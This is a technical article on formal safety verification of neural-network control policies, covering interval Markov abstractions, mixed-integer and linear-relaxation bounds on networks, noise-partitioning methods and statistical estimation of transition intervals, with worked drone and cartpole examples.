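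The proof requires only that the pieces cover the cell, that each successor region contain all the next states, and that each interval contain all the true probabilities. An analyst can therefore use any method that gives sound bounds on the network's probabilities.

### Turning the network into a mixed-integer programme

Bacci and Parker's networks consist of ReLU layers followed by a softmax. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum h of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z = max(h, 0). The last layer produces one unrestricted number per action, called a *logit*, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. Everything before the softmax is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear programme can represent it exactly. This kind of programme maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

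The encoding gives each neuron a binary variable y, which is 0 or 1, and uses a constant M that is at least as large as |h| can ever get on the cell. The constraints are

- 0 ≤ z − h ≤ M · y
- 0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − y)

If y = 0, the first line forces z = h, and the second then requires h to be at least 0, so the neuron is active and passes its input on. If y = 1, the second line forces z = 0, and the first then requires h to be at most 0, so the neuron is switched off. For example, h = 2 allows only y = 0, which gives z = 2, and h = −3 allows only y = 1, which gives z = 0.

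If M is too small, the constraints exclude values that the network produces, and the resulting bounds may be wrong. An M larger than necessary slows the solver. The solver first lets y take fractional values, then fixes the binary variables one after another. The fractional problem is easy to solve, but its answer is too optimistic. With h = 2 and M = 10, it allows z to be as large as 6, at y = 0.4, while M = 3 allows at most 2.5. Calculating a separate M for each neuron from the limits of the cell therefore speeds up the solver. If h has the same sign throughout the cell, the neuron needs no binary variable.

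The last constraints require the input to lie in the cell, with one linear inequality for each direction of the template, and define the logits as linear functions of the last hidden layer. The solver then maximizes and minimizes each logit, which takes two optimizations per action. The cruise controller has two actions and 128 hidden units, so each cell requires four optimizations with up to 128 binary variables each.

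If the solver runs out of time while maximizing a logit over a cell, the analyst can still get a sound result by using the solver's current upper bound, which the logit can't exceed at any state in the cell. The largest value the solver has found at an actual state may be too low to serve as a bound, since another state in the cell may have a larger logit.

### From logits to probabilities

The solver can't optimize the probabilities directly, because the softmax is not piecewise linear. With logits z₁, …, zₙ, the probability of action j is

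πⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(zⱼ) + Σ exp(zᵢ)) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)),

where both sums run over all actions i other than j. The second form shows that πⱼ rises with its own logit and falls with every other one. If each logit zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ throughout the cell, πⱼ can't exceed its value at uⱼ and the lower ends of all the others:

upper probability of j = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ)).

Swapping the upper and lower ends gives the lower probability, exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + Σ exp(uᵢ)). This is always positive, so softmax intervals meet Bacci and Parker's requirement that every possible transition have a positive lower bound.

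For a controller with three actions, the calculation might look like this, with lower ends rounded down and upper ends rounded up to keep them sound:

| Action | Logit range | Probability range |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 to 2 | 0.506 to 0.844 |
| Coast | 0 to 0.5 | 0.106 to 0.349 |
| Accelerate | −1 to 0 | 0.039 to 0.212 |

The upper end for braking is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 7.389 / 8.757 ≈ 0.844. If coasting and accelerating lead to the same region, that region gets the interval from 0.145 to 0.561. But the probabilities must sum to 1, and braking has a probability between 0.506 and 0.844, so the probability of the other region must be between 0.156 and 0.494. Solving the interval model accounts for this automatically.

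Bacci and Parker print 1 − lᵢ where the correct formula has lᵢ, so their printed formula does not give an upper bound. If a network has two actions and both logits are 0 in every state, each action has probability 0.5, but the printed formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. For braking in the table, it yields 0.42, which is below the lower bound of 0.506. The result is too small whenever the other actions' lower logits are below 0.5. Adding the same number to all the logits also changes the result, although it does not change the policy's probabilities.

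Bacci's thesis contains the same expression, so the error did not arise in typesetting the paper. It may be just a notation mistake. For two actions, the upper *probability* of one is 1 minus the lower probability of the other, and the authors may have misapplied that rule to logits in the written formula but programmed the calculation correctly. Neither text shows whether the code has the same error. The code is public in phate09's *SafeDRL* repository, but the heading for the 2022 paper's instructions has nothing under it. Anyone relying on the published bounds, such as the 0.031 for the cruise controller, should first check the softmax calculation in that code.

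Even the correct formula can give loose bounds, since it combines extremes that may occur in different states. For example, if two logits are always equal and rise together from 0 to 2 across the cell, both actions have probability 0.5 everywhere, but the separate logit ranges give an interval from about 0.12 to 0.88.

Optimizing differences of logits, which are also linear in the last hidden layer, avoids much of this loss. By the second form of the softmax, the smallest values of zᵢ − zⱼ over the cell give an upper bound on πⱼ, and the largest values give a lower bound. These bounds are never looser than those from separate logits. With two actions they are exact, because πⱼ then depends on a single difference, and they take two optimizations per cell instead of four. Both methods take six with three actions, and the method with differences takes more with four or more actions.

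### The earlier method for deterministic policies

Intervals are unnecessary if the policy is deterministic and the only randomness comes from faults with fixed probabilities. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) treats this case with a method called MOSAIC. Its fault model gives each action a probability distribution over what the machine actually does. For example, the machine may not carry out an action, or a "sticky" actuator may carry it out twice within one time step.

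MOSAIC divides each cell into pieces on which the network always picks the same action. All states in a piece have the same fault probabilities, so the abstraction is an ordinary MDP with one choice per piece. For example, if the network pushes a pendulum to the left in a piece, and each action has a 0.2 probability of being repeated, the model moves to the region reached by one push with probability 0.8 and to the region reached by two pushes with probability 0.2. Maximizing over the choices gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

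To find the pieces, Bacci and Parker add a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive where it doesn't. They compute bounds on this output over a rectangle. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the rectangle, and if the lower bound is positive, the network never picks the action there. Otherwise they halve the rectangle along its longest side and repeat, down to a minimum size. For soundness, a rectangle that is still undecided at that size has to be treated as one where the network may or may not pick the action.

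MOSAIC was tested on two standard balancing tasks, with sticky actions at probability 0.2 and networks with three layers of 64 units. The pendulum has two state variables, its angle and angular velocity. The cartpole, a pole on a moving cart, has those two plus the cart's position and speed.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| States in the model | about 160,000, then 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
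| Running time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

The upper bound on the failure probability was 0 for part of the pendulum's start region, which proved that part safe, and refinement enlarged it. Most of the cartpole's start region had bounds close to 0, but Bacci reports a few outliers of up to 0.33. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, so the outliers may come from dangerous starting positions or from a coarse abstraction. Runs with longer horizons timed out because the number of states grew exponentially.

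MOSAIC can't represent a policy that picks actions at random. MOSAIC's fault probabilities depend only on the action, whereas a softmax policy's action probabilities generally differ slightly between neighbouring states, so dividing a cell into pieces with constant probabilities would take infinitely many pieces. The 2022 method avoids this by using intervals.

### Replacing the mixed-integer step

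MOSAIC bounded the network by *linear relaxation* instead of solving mixed-integer programmes, and newer tools have developed this technique much further. If a neuron's input h can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its output lies between max(h, 0) and the straight line u(h − l)/(u − l). The relaxation is sound but inexact. With inputs from −1 to 2, for example, the line has the value 2/3 at h = 0, where the true output is 0. Newer methods bound each neuron's output with one linear function above and one below, then substitute these functions backwards through the layers. Each logit, or difference of logits, then lies between two linear functions of the state, whose extremes over a cell are easy to compute.

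*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN as a current tool of this kind. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, which splits the input region or a neuron's on and off cases and bounds each part separately. The survey also includes Marabou and NeuralSAT, which check properties of a network exactly. Because the problem is NP-hard, the worst-case running time of all exact methods grows exponentially with network size. Like the mixed-integer step, most of these tools analyse only a single decision of the policy. The interval model handles the sequence of steps.

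The model does not need exact bounds, so the analyst can stop the branching early and accept a slightly wider interval. If both logits of a two-action network are 0 and the tool's bounds on each logit are off by 0.1 in each direction, the interval for each action's probability runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Whether stopping early saves time overall depends on the splitting rule. Bacci and Parker split a cell when its probability interval is too wide, so looser network bounds cause more splits, and each split creates more successor regions.

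PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, uses sampling to tighten linear relaxations. Its bounds are sound only with a certain probability, so the risk of an error grows with the number of cells in the model. If each bound is wrong with probability at most one in a million and the model uses 100,000 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10 per cent. The final result therefore needs a stated confidence level, unlike a result based on mixed-integer bounds.

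Some methods handle the softmax directly. *Affine arithmetic* writes every quantity in the network as a linear function of shared variables, which preserves the link between logits that rise together. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows how to carry this representation through ReLU and softmax functions, and reports tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic gives. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) enclose networks with other activation functions, including softmax, between two ReLU networks to calculate how a network's output is distributed when its input is random. Applied to a cell, the same enclosure would let a mixed-integer solver bound an action's probability without first bounding the logits separately, though the additional neurons would make each programme larger.

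A related kind of abstraction already uses exact network solvers. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) use Marabou to help decide which transitions between cells a policy makes possible. They consider deterministic policies in random environments, with integer state variables and no step limit. On 16 of 32 benchmark cases, they narrowed the range for the worst-case failure probability to a width of 0.05 within 12 hours. They describe research on verifying neural policies under probabilistic behaviour as scarce, and mention only two works on policies that choose at random in a deterministic environment: Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper and a 2025 successor.

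That successor, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), changes how the policy is trained. A network that receives the cell as input instead of the exact state gives the same action probabilities everywhere in that cell, so bounding them takes a single evaluation of the network. Because this method requires training the policy, an existing network that takes exact states as input needs one of the other methods.

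## Building the model when the environment is random

Many trained policies are deterministic: the network always gives the same action in the same state, and the randomness comes from the environment. The closed loop then has the form

x′ = f(x, π(x), w).

Here π(x) is the policy's action in state x, w is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind, and the function f, the *dynamics*, gives the next state x′. The method below requires the analyst to know f and the distribution of w, and the disturbances at different steps must be independent. If the distribution is unknown, the analyst has to estimate the intervals from samples, and the intervals then hold only with a certain confidence.

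Bacci and Parker's successor regions are of little use when the environment is random. Gaussian noise, for example, can move the system any distance, so the region that contains every possible next state is the whole state space. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into a fixed grid.

1. Choose a bounded region of the state space and cut it into cells.
2. For each cell, bound the policy's action over all states in the cell.
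3. From this, bound the mean of the next state.
4. For each target cell, find the smallest and the largest probability of landing in it from any state in the source cell.
5. Send the probability of leaving the grid to one extra state that counts as unsafe.

Each cell gets a single set of intervals, so the result is an interval Markov chain. If the policy chooses from a few discrete actions and takes more than one of them within a cell, the analyst can split the cell or give it one choice per action. The second option makes the model an interval MDP.

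### A drone in a corridor

Suppose that a drone flies along a corridor, x metres to the right of the centre line, and that any position above x = 1 is unsafe. The policy steers back towards the centre with the action −0.1x. The next position is x − 0.1x + w, where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The next position therefore has mean 0.9x, and the probability that it is unsafe is

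1 − Φ((1 − 0.9x) / 0.2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The expression rises with x, so over the cell [0.4, 0.6] its extremes are at the two ends. From x = 0.4, the mean is 0.36, which is 3.2 standard deviations short of the unsafe set, and the probability is about 0.0007. From x = 0.6, the mean is 0.54, which is 2.3 standard deviations short, and the probability is about 0.0107. The interval is [0.0007, 0.0107].

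Splitting the cell at 0.5, where the probability is about 0.0030, gives [0.0007, 0.0030] for the left half and [0.0030, 0.0107] for the right half. The right half keeps the original upper bound of 0.0107 because a drone at 0.6 has that probability of failing at the next step.

For a target cell with two ends, the largest probability may occur inside the source cell rather than at one of its ends, because a Gaussian variable is most likely to land in an interval when its mean is at the interval's centre. From [0.4, 0.6] back into [0.4, 0.6], the means run from 0.36 to 0.54. The probability is largest, 0.383, when the mean is at the centre, 0.5, and smallest, 0.306, when the mean is farthest from it, at 0.36. Checking only the two ends of the source cell would give a largest probability of 0.376, which is too low to be an upper bound.

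### Leaving the grid

The simplest way to bound the probability of leaving the grid is to treat the whole grid as one large target. In *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) compute the lower bound as 1 minus the largest probability of staying inside, and the upper bound as 1 minus the smallest. A run cannot return from the extra state, which represents everything outside the grid, so leaving the grid counts as a failure even if the run would have returned safely.

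This keeps the upper bound sound but can make it loose near a harmless edge. A drone at −1 has a mean next position of −0.9. If the grid stopped at −1, the drone would leave the grid on the harmless side with probability 0.31. Extending the grid to −2 reduces that probability to about 0.00000002.

The lower bound needs a different rule because leaving the grid on the harmless side is not a failure. The analyst can use one outside state for positions above 1 and another for positions below −2, and give the state below −2 the value 0 when computing the lower bound. Two states are unnecessary if the system is required to stay inside the grid, as Skovbekk and colleagues assume.

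### Bounding the action and the mean

If the policy is a neural network, the analyst can bound its output over a cell with the same mixed-integer programmes or linear relaxations used for random policies. The network outputs the action itself, so there is no softmax.

The bounds are looser if they ignore how the action depends on the state. Over the cell [0.4, 0.6], the drone's action lies between −0.06 and −0.04, and the mean lies between 0.36 and 0.54. Adding the ranges of position and action separately puts the mean between 0.34 and 0.56, because it combines a position from one end of the cell with an action from the other. With this wider range, the interval for the probability of landing in the unsafe set is [0.0005, 0.0139], and its upper end is 30 per cent too high.

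Linear relaxation can avoid this loss because its bounds are linear functions of the state. In the example, the action is exactly −0.1x, and substituting this into x + u gives 0.9x again. If the dynamics are also a neural network, the analyst can join the two networks and relax them together.

### Gaussian noise in several dimensions

Suppose that the state has n coordinates and that the noise is Gaussian and independent across them, which means that its covariance matrix is diagonal. If the next state has mean m, the probability of landing in the rectangular cell [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ] is a product of one-dimensional probabilities:

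Π [Φ((bᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ) − Φ((aᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ)],

where σᵢ is the standard deviation in coordinate i.

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, enclose the possible means in a box and apply the centre rule to each coordinate separately. Within the box, they choose the value of mᵢ nearest to the centre of [aᵢ, bᵢ] for the upper bound and the value farthest from it for the lower bound. Each pair of cells then requires two evaluations of the formula instead of an optimization. Target cells that lie in the same direction from the box share their nearest and farthest points, so the program finds these points only once per group.

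The box can loosen the bounds because it contains mean vectors that no state in the source cell produces. Suppose that both standard deviations are 1, the target is the unit square, and the possible means lie on the line segment from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), so that one coordinate falls as the other rises. The probability of landing in the square is 0.093 at either end of the segment and 0.117 in the middle. The box around the segment also contains (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the square, and (1.5, 1.5), which is one standard deviation from the centre in each coordinate. The product of the separate bounds therefore runs from 0.058 to 0.147, a range almost four times as wide as the true one.

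Adams and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses a polytope instead of a box. The probability is a log-concave function of the mean, so its minimum over a polytope is at a corner, and a standard convex solver can find the maximum. In their experiments, they used the polytope's corners only for lower bounds on transitions into cells that overlap the enclosure of the means, and the faster box for everything else.

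Mathiesen and colleagues point out another reason the bounds can be loose. Even if every interval is exact and the noise is independent across coordinates, the adversary may pick a joint distribution that is not a product of one distribution per coordinate. Their product-form model rules out such distributions.

When the noise is correlated, Adams and colleagues rotate and rescale the state space so that the noise components become independent, each with standard deviation 1, and then lay the grid in the new coordinates. The cells are tilted in the original space, so they may not line up with the edges of the unsafe set, and this misalignment loosens the bounds.

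### Noise of any shape

The formula above requires additive Gaussian noise. Skovbekk and colleagues allow almost any distribution, and the noise may also multiply the state or enter the dynamics in some other way. They divide the set of possible noise values into pieces. For a source cell q and a noise piece c, let R(q, c) be the set of all next states f(x, π(x), w) with x in q and w in c. Then, for a target cell t:

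- The lower probability is the sum of P(c) over all pieces with R(q, c) entirely inside t.
- The upper probability is the sum of P(c) over all pieces for which R(q, c) touches t.

The lower sum is sound because every noise value in such a piece carries every state of q into t. The upper sum is sound because the remaining pieces can't carry any state of q there. A set that is larger than R(q, c) also works, so the analyst can use any tool that encloses the reachable states of a nonlinear system. (Skovbekk and colleagues' theorem prints the upper sum with the condition reversed, but their proof has it right, as does the restatement by Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*.)

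The quality of the bounds depends on where we cut the range of the noise. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, the noise is uniform on [−1, 1] and they cut this interval into five equal pieces. None of the five reachable sets fits inside any cell, so every lower probability is 0.

For additive noise in one dimension, Skovbekk and colleagues derive the best places to divide the noise range into intervals. Let the target be [A, B] and let the next state without noise lie in [C, D]. Noise between A − C and B − D moves all of [C, D] into the target. If A − C exceeds B − D, no noise value can do this, and the lower bound on the transition probability is 0. Noise between A − D and B − C moves at least part of [C, D] into the target. If positive noise multiplies the state instead, the differences become ratios, such as A/C and B/D. Three noise intervals per coordinate are enough for each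 bound, provided that the noise coordinates are uncorrelated, each one affects only its own state coordinate and always moves it in the same direction, and the reachable sets have no holes.

For the drone's transition into the unsafe set, the cuts are at 0.64 and 0.46, and they give the same interval as before, [0.0007, 0.0107]. For ordinary cells, even the best cuts do much worse than the Gaussian formula:

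| Target, from cell [0.4, 0.6] | Gaussian formula | Best noise pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.197 to 0.367 | 0.030 to 0.535 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.306 to 0.383 | 0.039 to 0.643 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.101 to 0.285 | 0.018 to 0.368 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.013 to 0.086 | 0.003 to 0.096 |
| above 1 | 0.0007 to 0.0107 | 0.0007 to 0.0107 |

The lower sum includes a noise value only if that value moves every state in the source cell into the target. The means cover a range 0.18 wide and the target is only 0.2 wide, so hardly any noise value does this. The Gaussian formula uses only each state's probability of landing in the target, and different states may get there with different noise values.

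The effect on the final bound is smaller than it appears from the table, because the adversary's probabilities must still sum to 1 and the upper probabilities of the most dangerous targets, at 0.8 and above, are nearly the same in both columns. Skovbekk and colleagues compared their method with one by Dutreix and Coogan designed for a narrower class of systems. On a linear system with truncated Gaussian noise, the lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely differed by 0.0008 on average and by at most 0.02. This is a single benchmark, though, and smaller cells do not always tighten loose noise-piece intervals. According to *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026), existing constructions for linear systems or additive Gaussian noise converge to the true probability as the cells shrink, but interval models built from reachable sets have no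 such guarantee.

The running time depends heavily on the dynamics. Skovbekk and colleagues needed about two minutes for a two-dimensional linear system with multiplicative noise. For the Duffing oscillator, which is also two-dimensional but chaotic, they enclosed the reachable sets with Taylor models, and ten steps took 4.5 hours.

### Dynamics learned by a neural network

Engineers often have no equations for a machine, so they train a neural network to predict its next state. Adams and colleagues treat the network's output as the mean of the next state and add Gaussian noise. For each cell, they use linear relaxation to get two linear bounds on the network, and evaluate these at the cell's corners to enclose the means. They then use the Gaussian formula.

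In their problems, a controller switches between several networks, each of which can represent the machine together with one feedback policy. They look for the switching rule with the best guaranteed probability of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. With only one network to choose from, the same construction verifies a fixed policy. The cell counts are those of the final grids, after repeated splitting of the cells that caused the most uncertainty:

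| System | Network | Cells | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 state variables | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 state variables (a car) | 4 layers of 50 neurons | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 state variables | 5 layers of 100 neurons | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

In the five-variable problem, building the model took 1.5 of the 2 hours. Mathiesen and colleagues later tried the same construction on a larger problem, a network with two layers of 256 neurons that imitates the cartpole. With 192,000 cells, building the model took 42,326 seconds, or almost 12 hours, while building their own product-form model took 236 seconds. Both methods gave bounds of little use. With the construction of Adams and colleagues, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps averaged 0.000 over the cells, and the average gap between the bounds was 0.72.

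All these bounds hold for the network plus the assumed noise. If the network predicts the real machine badly in some part of the state space, the machine's actual probability of reaching an unsafe state may fall outside the bounds, even when they are sound for the model.

### Dynamics with uncertain weights

A *Bayesian neural network* represents some of this uncertainty. It has a probability distribution over its weights, the *posterior*, instead of one value for each weight. The posterior is wider where the training data constrain the weights less. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues use such a network to model the dynamics in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024), which extends a method first presented in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). They compute a lower bound on the probability that a policy reaches a goal region within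 a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state.

The method works backwards from the goal, where the bound is 1. For every other cell and time step, it does the following:

1. Bound the policy's action over the cell, which gives a box of actions.
2. Choose a threshold v, such as 0.9.
3. Draw weights from the posterior and widen each draw into a small box of weights.
4. Push the cell, the action box and the weight box through the network, and add the range that contains each noise coordinate with probability η. This gives a box of next states.
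5. Accept the weight box if every cell that this box touches already has a bound of at least v.
6. Set the new bound to v · ηⁿ · (posterior probability of all accepted weight boxes), where n is the number of state variables.

With v = 0.9, η = 0.99, n = 4 and accepted boxes that hold 80 per cent of the posterior probability, the new bound is 0.9 × 0.961 × 0.8 ≈ 0.69. The random draws only determine which weight boxes the program tries, so drawing too few makes the bound looser but still valid.

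The factor ηⁿ applies at every step. Wicker and colleagues used η = 0.99 in their experiments. With that value and four state variables, the bound for a start that needs ten steps to reach the goal can't exceed 0.961¹⁰ ≈ 0.67, however good the policy is. The first step also loses the link between state and action, since it replaces the policy with a box.

If the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least r, it enters the unsafe set before reaching the goal with probability at most 1 − r. This bound on failure can be very loose, because 1 − r also includes the probability of runs that stay safe but never reach the goal. The bound doesn't cover failures after the system reaches the goal. The method computes no upper bound on success, so it can't prove that a policy is dangerous.

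Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a puck steering around obstacles, with two position and two velocity variables. In three obstacle layouts, ordinary learned policies succeeded in 79 to 82 per cent of simulated runs, but the guaranteed probability averaged only 0.19 to 0.21. The comparison is rough because the guaranteed probability is averaged over the whole state space. Policies that they optimized for the guarantee succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, with average guarantees of 0.60 to 0.79. Verifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

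Deeper networks gave looser bounds. With 12 neurons per layer, the average guarantee was 0.811 for one layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more samples from the posterior raised the three-layer average to 0.867 and increased the running time by half, so much of the drop came from the limited number of samples.

A policy can have a higher guarantee without being safer. Wicker and colleagues compared two ways of approximating the posterior over the model's weights for the first layout. Learned policies had an average guarantee of 0.399 with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution, and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples. The researchers note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, so part of the difference may come from overconfidence in the model.

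The model also draws new weights at every step, whereas a real machine follows the same physics throughout. Suppose one tenth of the posterior probability belongs to networks in which the puck drifts towards a wall, and the puck crashes after drifting for two steps in a row. The probability of a crash within two steps is 0.1 if one network governs the whole run, but 0.01 if the weights are redrawn at each step. A guarantee computed with redrawn weights can therefore be too optimistic for a machine whose dynamics are fixed but unknown.

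### The memory cost

An interval model with N cells and one choice per cell has up to N² transitions, each stored as a lower and an upper bound on its probability. Halving the width of the cells in n dimensions multiplies N by 2ⁿ and the memory by 4ⁿ, which is a factor of 256 for four state variables.

Mathiesen and colleagues calculated the memory needed for linear systems with each axis divided into eight parts, which is still a coarse grid. A six-dimensional system has 262,144 cells and requires about 1.1 terabytes, while a seven-dimensional system has 2,097,152 cells and requires 70.4 terabytes. Their product-form model, which stores separate intervals for each coordinate, needed only 237 megabytes for the first system and 2.3 gigabytes for the second.

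These figures assume that the program stores every transition. For the cartpole network with its two actions, a full table would take about 1.2 terabytes, but measured memory use was 1.6 gigabytes, presumably because most of the probabilities were too small for the program to record.

An analyst can also drop unlikely transitions without making the bound unsound. For each source cell, the model keeps only the target cells near the possible means. It then adds δ, the largest probability of landing anywhere in the dropped cells, to the upper probability of the unsafe state. This treats every dropped transition as a failure and raises the upper bound by at most kδ over k steps. With δ = 10⁻⁹ and 100 steps, the increase is at most one in ten million. For the lower bound, the model must instead assign the dropped probability to a state with value 0.

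## Estimating the intervals from data

If the dynamics or the distribution of the disturbance is unknown, the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities from observed moves. No amount of data can make an interval narrower than [0, 1] certain to contain the true probability. For example, a fair die could show the same face a million times in a row (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024, *What Are the Odds?*).

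The guarantee now involves two probabilities. An analyst might report with 99 per cent confidence that the chance of a crash within 7 steps is at most 4 per cent. The 4 per cent refers to runs of the system and the 99 per cent to the draw of the data. If many teams repeated the calculation with fresh data, at most about one in a hundred would get a model with at least one interval that misses the true value. Whenever all the intervals contain the true values, the earlier soundness proof applies unchanged.

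### The interval for one transition

Suppose N independent samples start in the same state and n of them land in a particular successor state. Let α be the error probability the analyst accepts for this transition.

Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed fraction n/N misses the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to α gives the interval n/N ± ε with

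ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2N)).

*Clopper–Pearson intervals* use the exact binomial distribution instead. The upper end is the probability p at which the chance of n or fewer hits is α/2, and the lower end is the p at which the chance of n or more hits is α/2. If n is 0, the lower end is 0, and if n equals N, the upper end is 1.

The Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, because Hoeffding's inequality only bounds the binomial probabilities that Clopper and Pearson calculate exactly. The difference is greatest for rare transitions, which are common in a fine grid. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes both methods and uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments because it is typically tighter.

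### All transitions at once

The safety bound needs every interval to be right at the same time. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of m intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. An analyst who accepts a total error of 1 per cent over 1,000 transitions can therefore allow each one α = 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. With 10,000 samples per state, the Hoeffding half-width is

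ε = √(ln 200,000 / 20,000) ≈ 0.025.

The number of transitions has little effect on the half-width because it enters the formula through a logarithm. A million transitions would raise the half-width only to 0.031. Halving the half-width takes four times as many samples. The union bound also holds when the errors depend on each other, so several cells can use the same noise samples.

With the same α and N, Clopper–Pearson gives about [0.006, 0.015] for a successor with 100 hits and [0, 0.0012] for one with no hits. If the unsafe set is a successor with no hits and the system faces this risk at each of 20 steps, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.39 with Hoeffding and 0.024 with Clopper–Pearson.

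### Cells with many successors

Suppose the 1,000 transitions belong to ten states with 100 successors each, and every successor received 100 of its state's 10,000 samples. Each Hoeffding interval is then [0, 0.035]. Since all the lower ends are 0, the adversary can put all the probability on any 29 successors. If 30 of the 100 lead to a crash, the observed crash frequency is 0.3, but the upper bound on the crash probability is 1.

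One remedy is to bound the whole distribution at once. The *L1 distance* between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For k successors, the true distribution lies within an L1 distance of

r = √(2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/α) / N)

of the observed one, with probability at least 1 − α. The ten states need only ten such statements, so α is 0.001 and r is 0.123. The adversary can move at most half of this, 0.062, onto the dangerous successors.

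| Dangerous successors | Observed frequency | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The L1 bound works best when many successors are dangerous and worst when only one is. Its radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of successors, and Meggendorfer and colleagues note that it scales poorly for this reason.

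*Scenario methods* treat each noise sample as a constraint in an optimization problem and bound the probability that the solution violates the constraint from a new sample. They also produce transition intervals, but Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the scenario-based intervals in one earlier method are a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Knowing which transitions are impossible helps more, because it sets their upper ends to 0 and reduces the number of intervals in the union bound. Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, since an unseen transition may just be very rare. In some experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, a successor with an upper end of 0.0012 must be impossible.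 This assumption is hard to justify for cells of a continuous system, where the probability of landing in a cell can fall gradually towards 0 with distance. A physical limit on the disturbance is a better reason to rule out distant cells.

### Sampling until the bound is tight enough

Analysts often collect some data, solve the model, find the gap too wide and collect more. If they use the same α in every round, the stated confidence no longer holds. A Hoeffding interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but the observed fraction keeps fluctuating as data are added, and over an endless series of checks the interval will repeatedly exclude the true probability. An analyst who uses the results to decide when to stop may stop when this happens.

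*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) finds this mistake in most earlier work on repeated sampling and concludes that it invalidates the correctness proofs. A simple repair is to allot half of the permitted error to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on. The paper instead uses *confidence sequences*, intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Together with other improvements, these reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best tool.

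### From single states to cells

Samples from a cell start in different states, so the fraction that lands in a target cell estimates the average probability of landing there over those starting states. But the interval model requires the smallest and largest probabilities.

If the dynamics are known and only the noise distribution is unknown, the analyst can apply each noise sample to the whole cell. In the earlier drone example, a gust above 0.46 carries part of the cell [0.4, 0.6] into the unsafe set, and a gust above 0.64 carries all of it there. In 10,000 samples, we expect about 107 gusts of the first kind and 7 of the second. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 7 gusts and upper bound for 107 give the interval [0.00006, 0.016]. The exact interval is [0.0007, 0.0107], so the extra width comes from sampling.

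If the dynamics are unknown too, the analyst needs a limit on how differently two states can respond to the same gust. A *Lipschitz constant* L provides one: under the same action and noise, two states that are a distance d apart have next states at most L · d apart. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, use this as follows:

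1. Record triples of state, action and next state. The noise need not be observable.
2. Around each observed next state, draw a region large enough to contain the next state of every other point in the cell under the same noise.
3. Count the regions that lie entirely inside the target cell, and compute the lower end of the interval from that count.
4. Count the regions that touch the target cell, and compute the upper end from that count.

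For the drone with its policy, L is 0.9. If all samples start at the centre of the cell, the regions extend 0.09 to each side and give the same counts as before. If the samples start at random positions in the cell, many regions must be larger, and the probability of touching the unsafe set rises from 0.011 to 0.024. A simulator that can start every run at a chosen point therefore gives tighter intervals than logged data.

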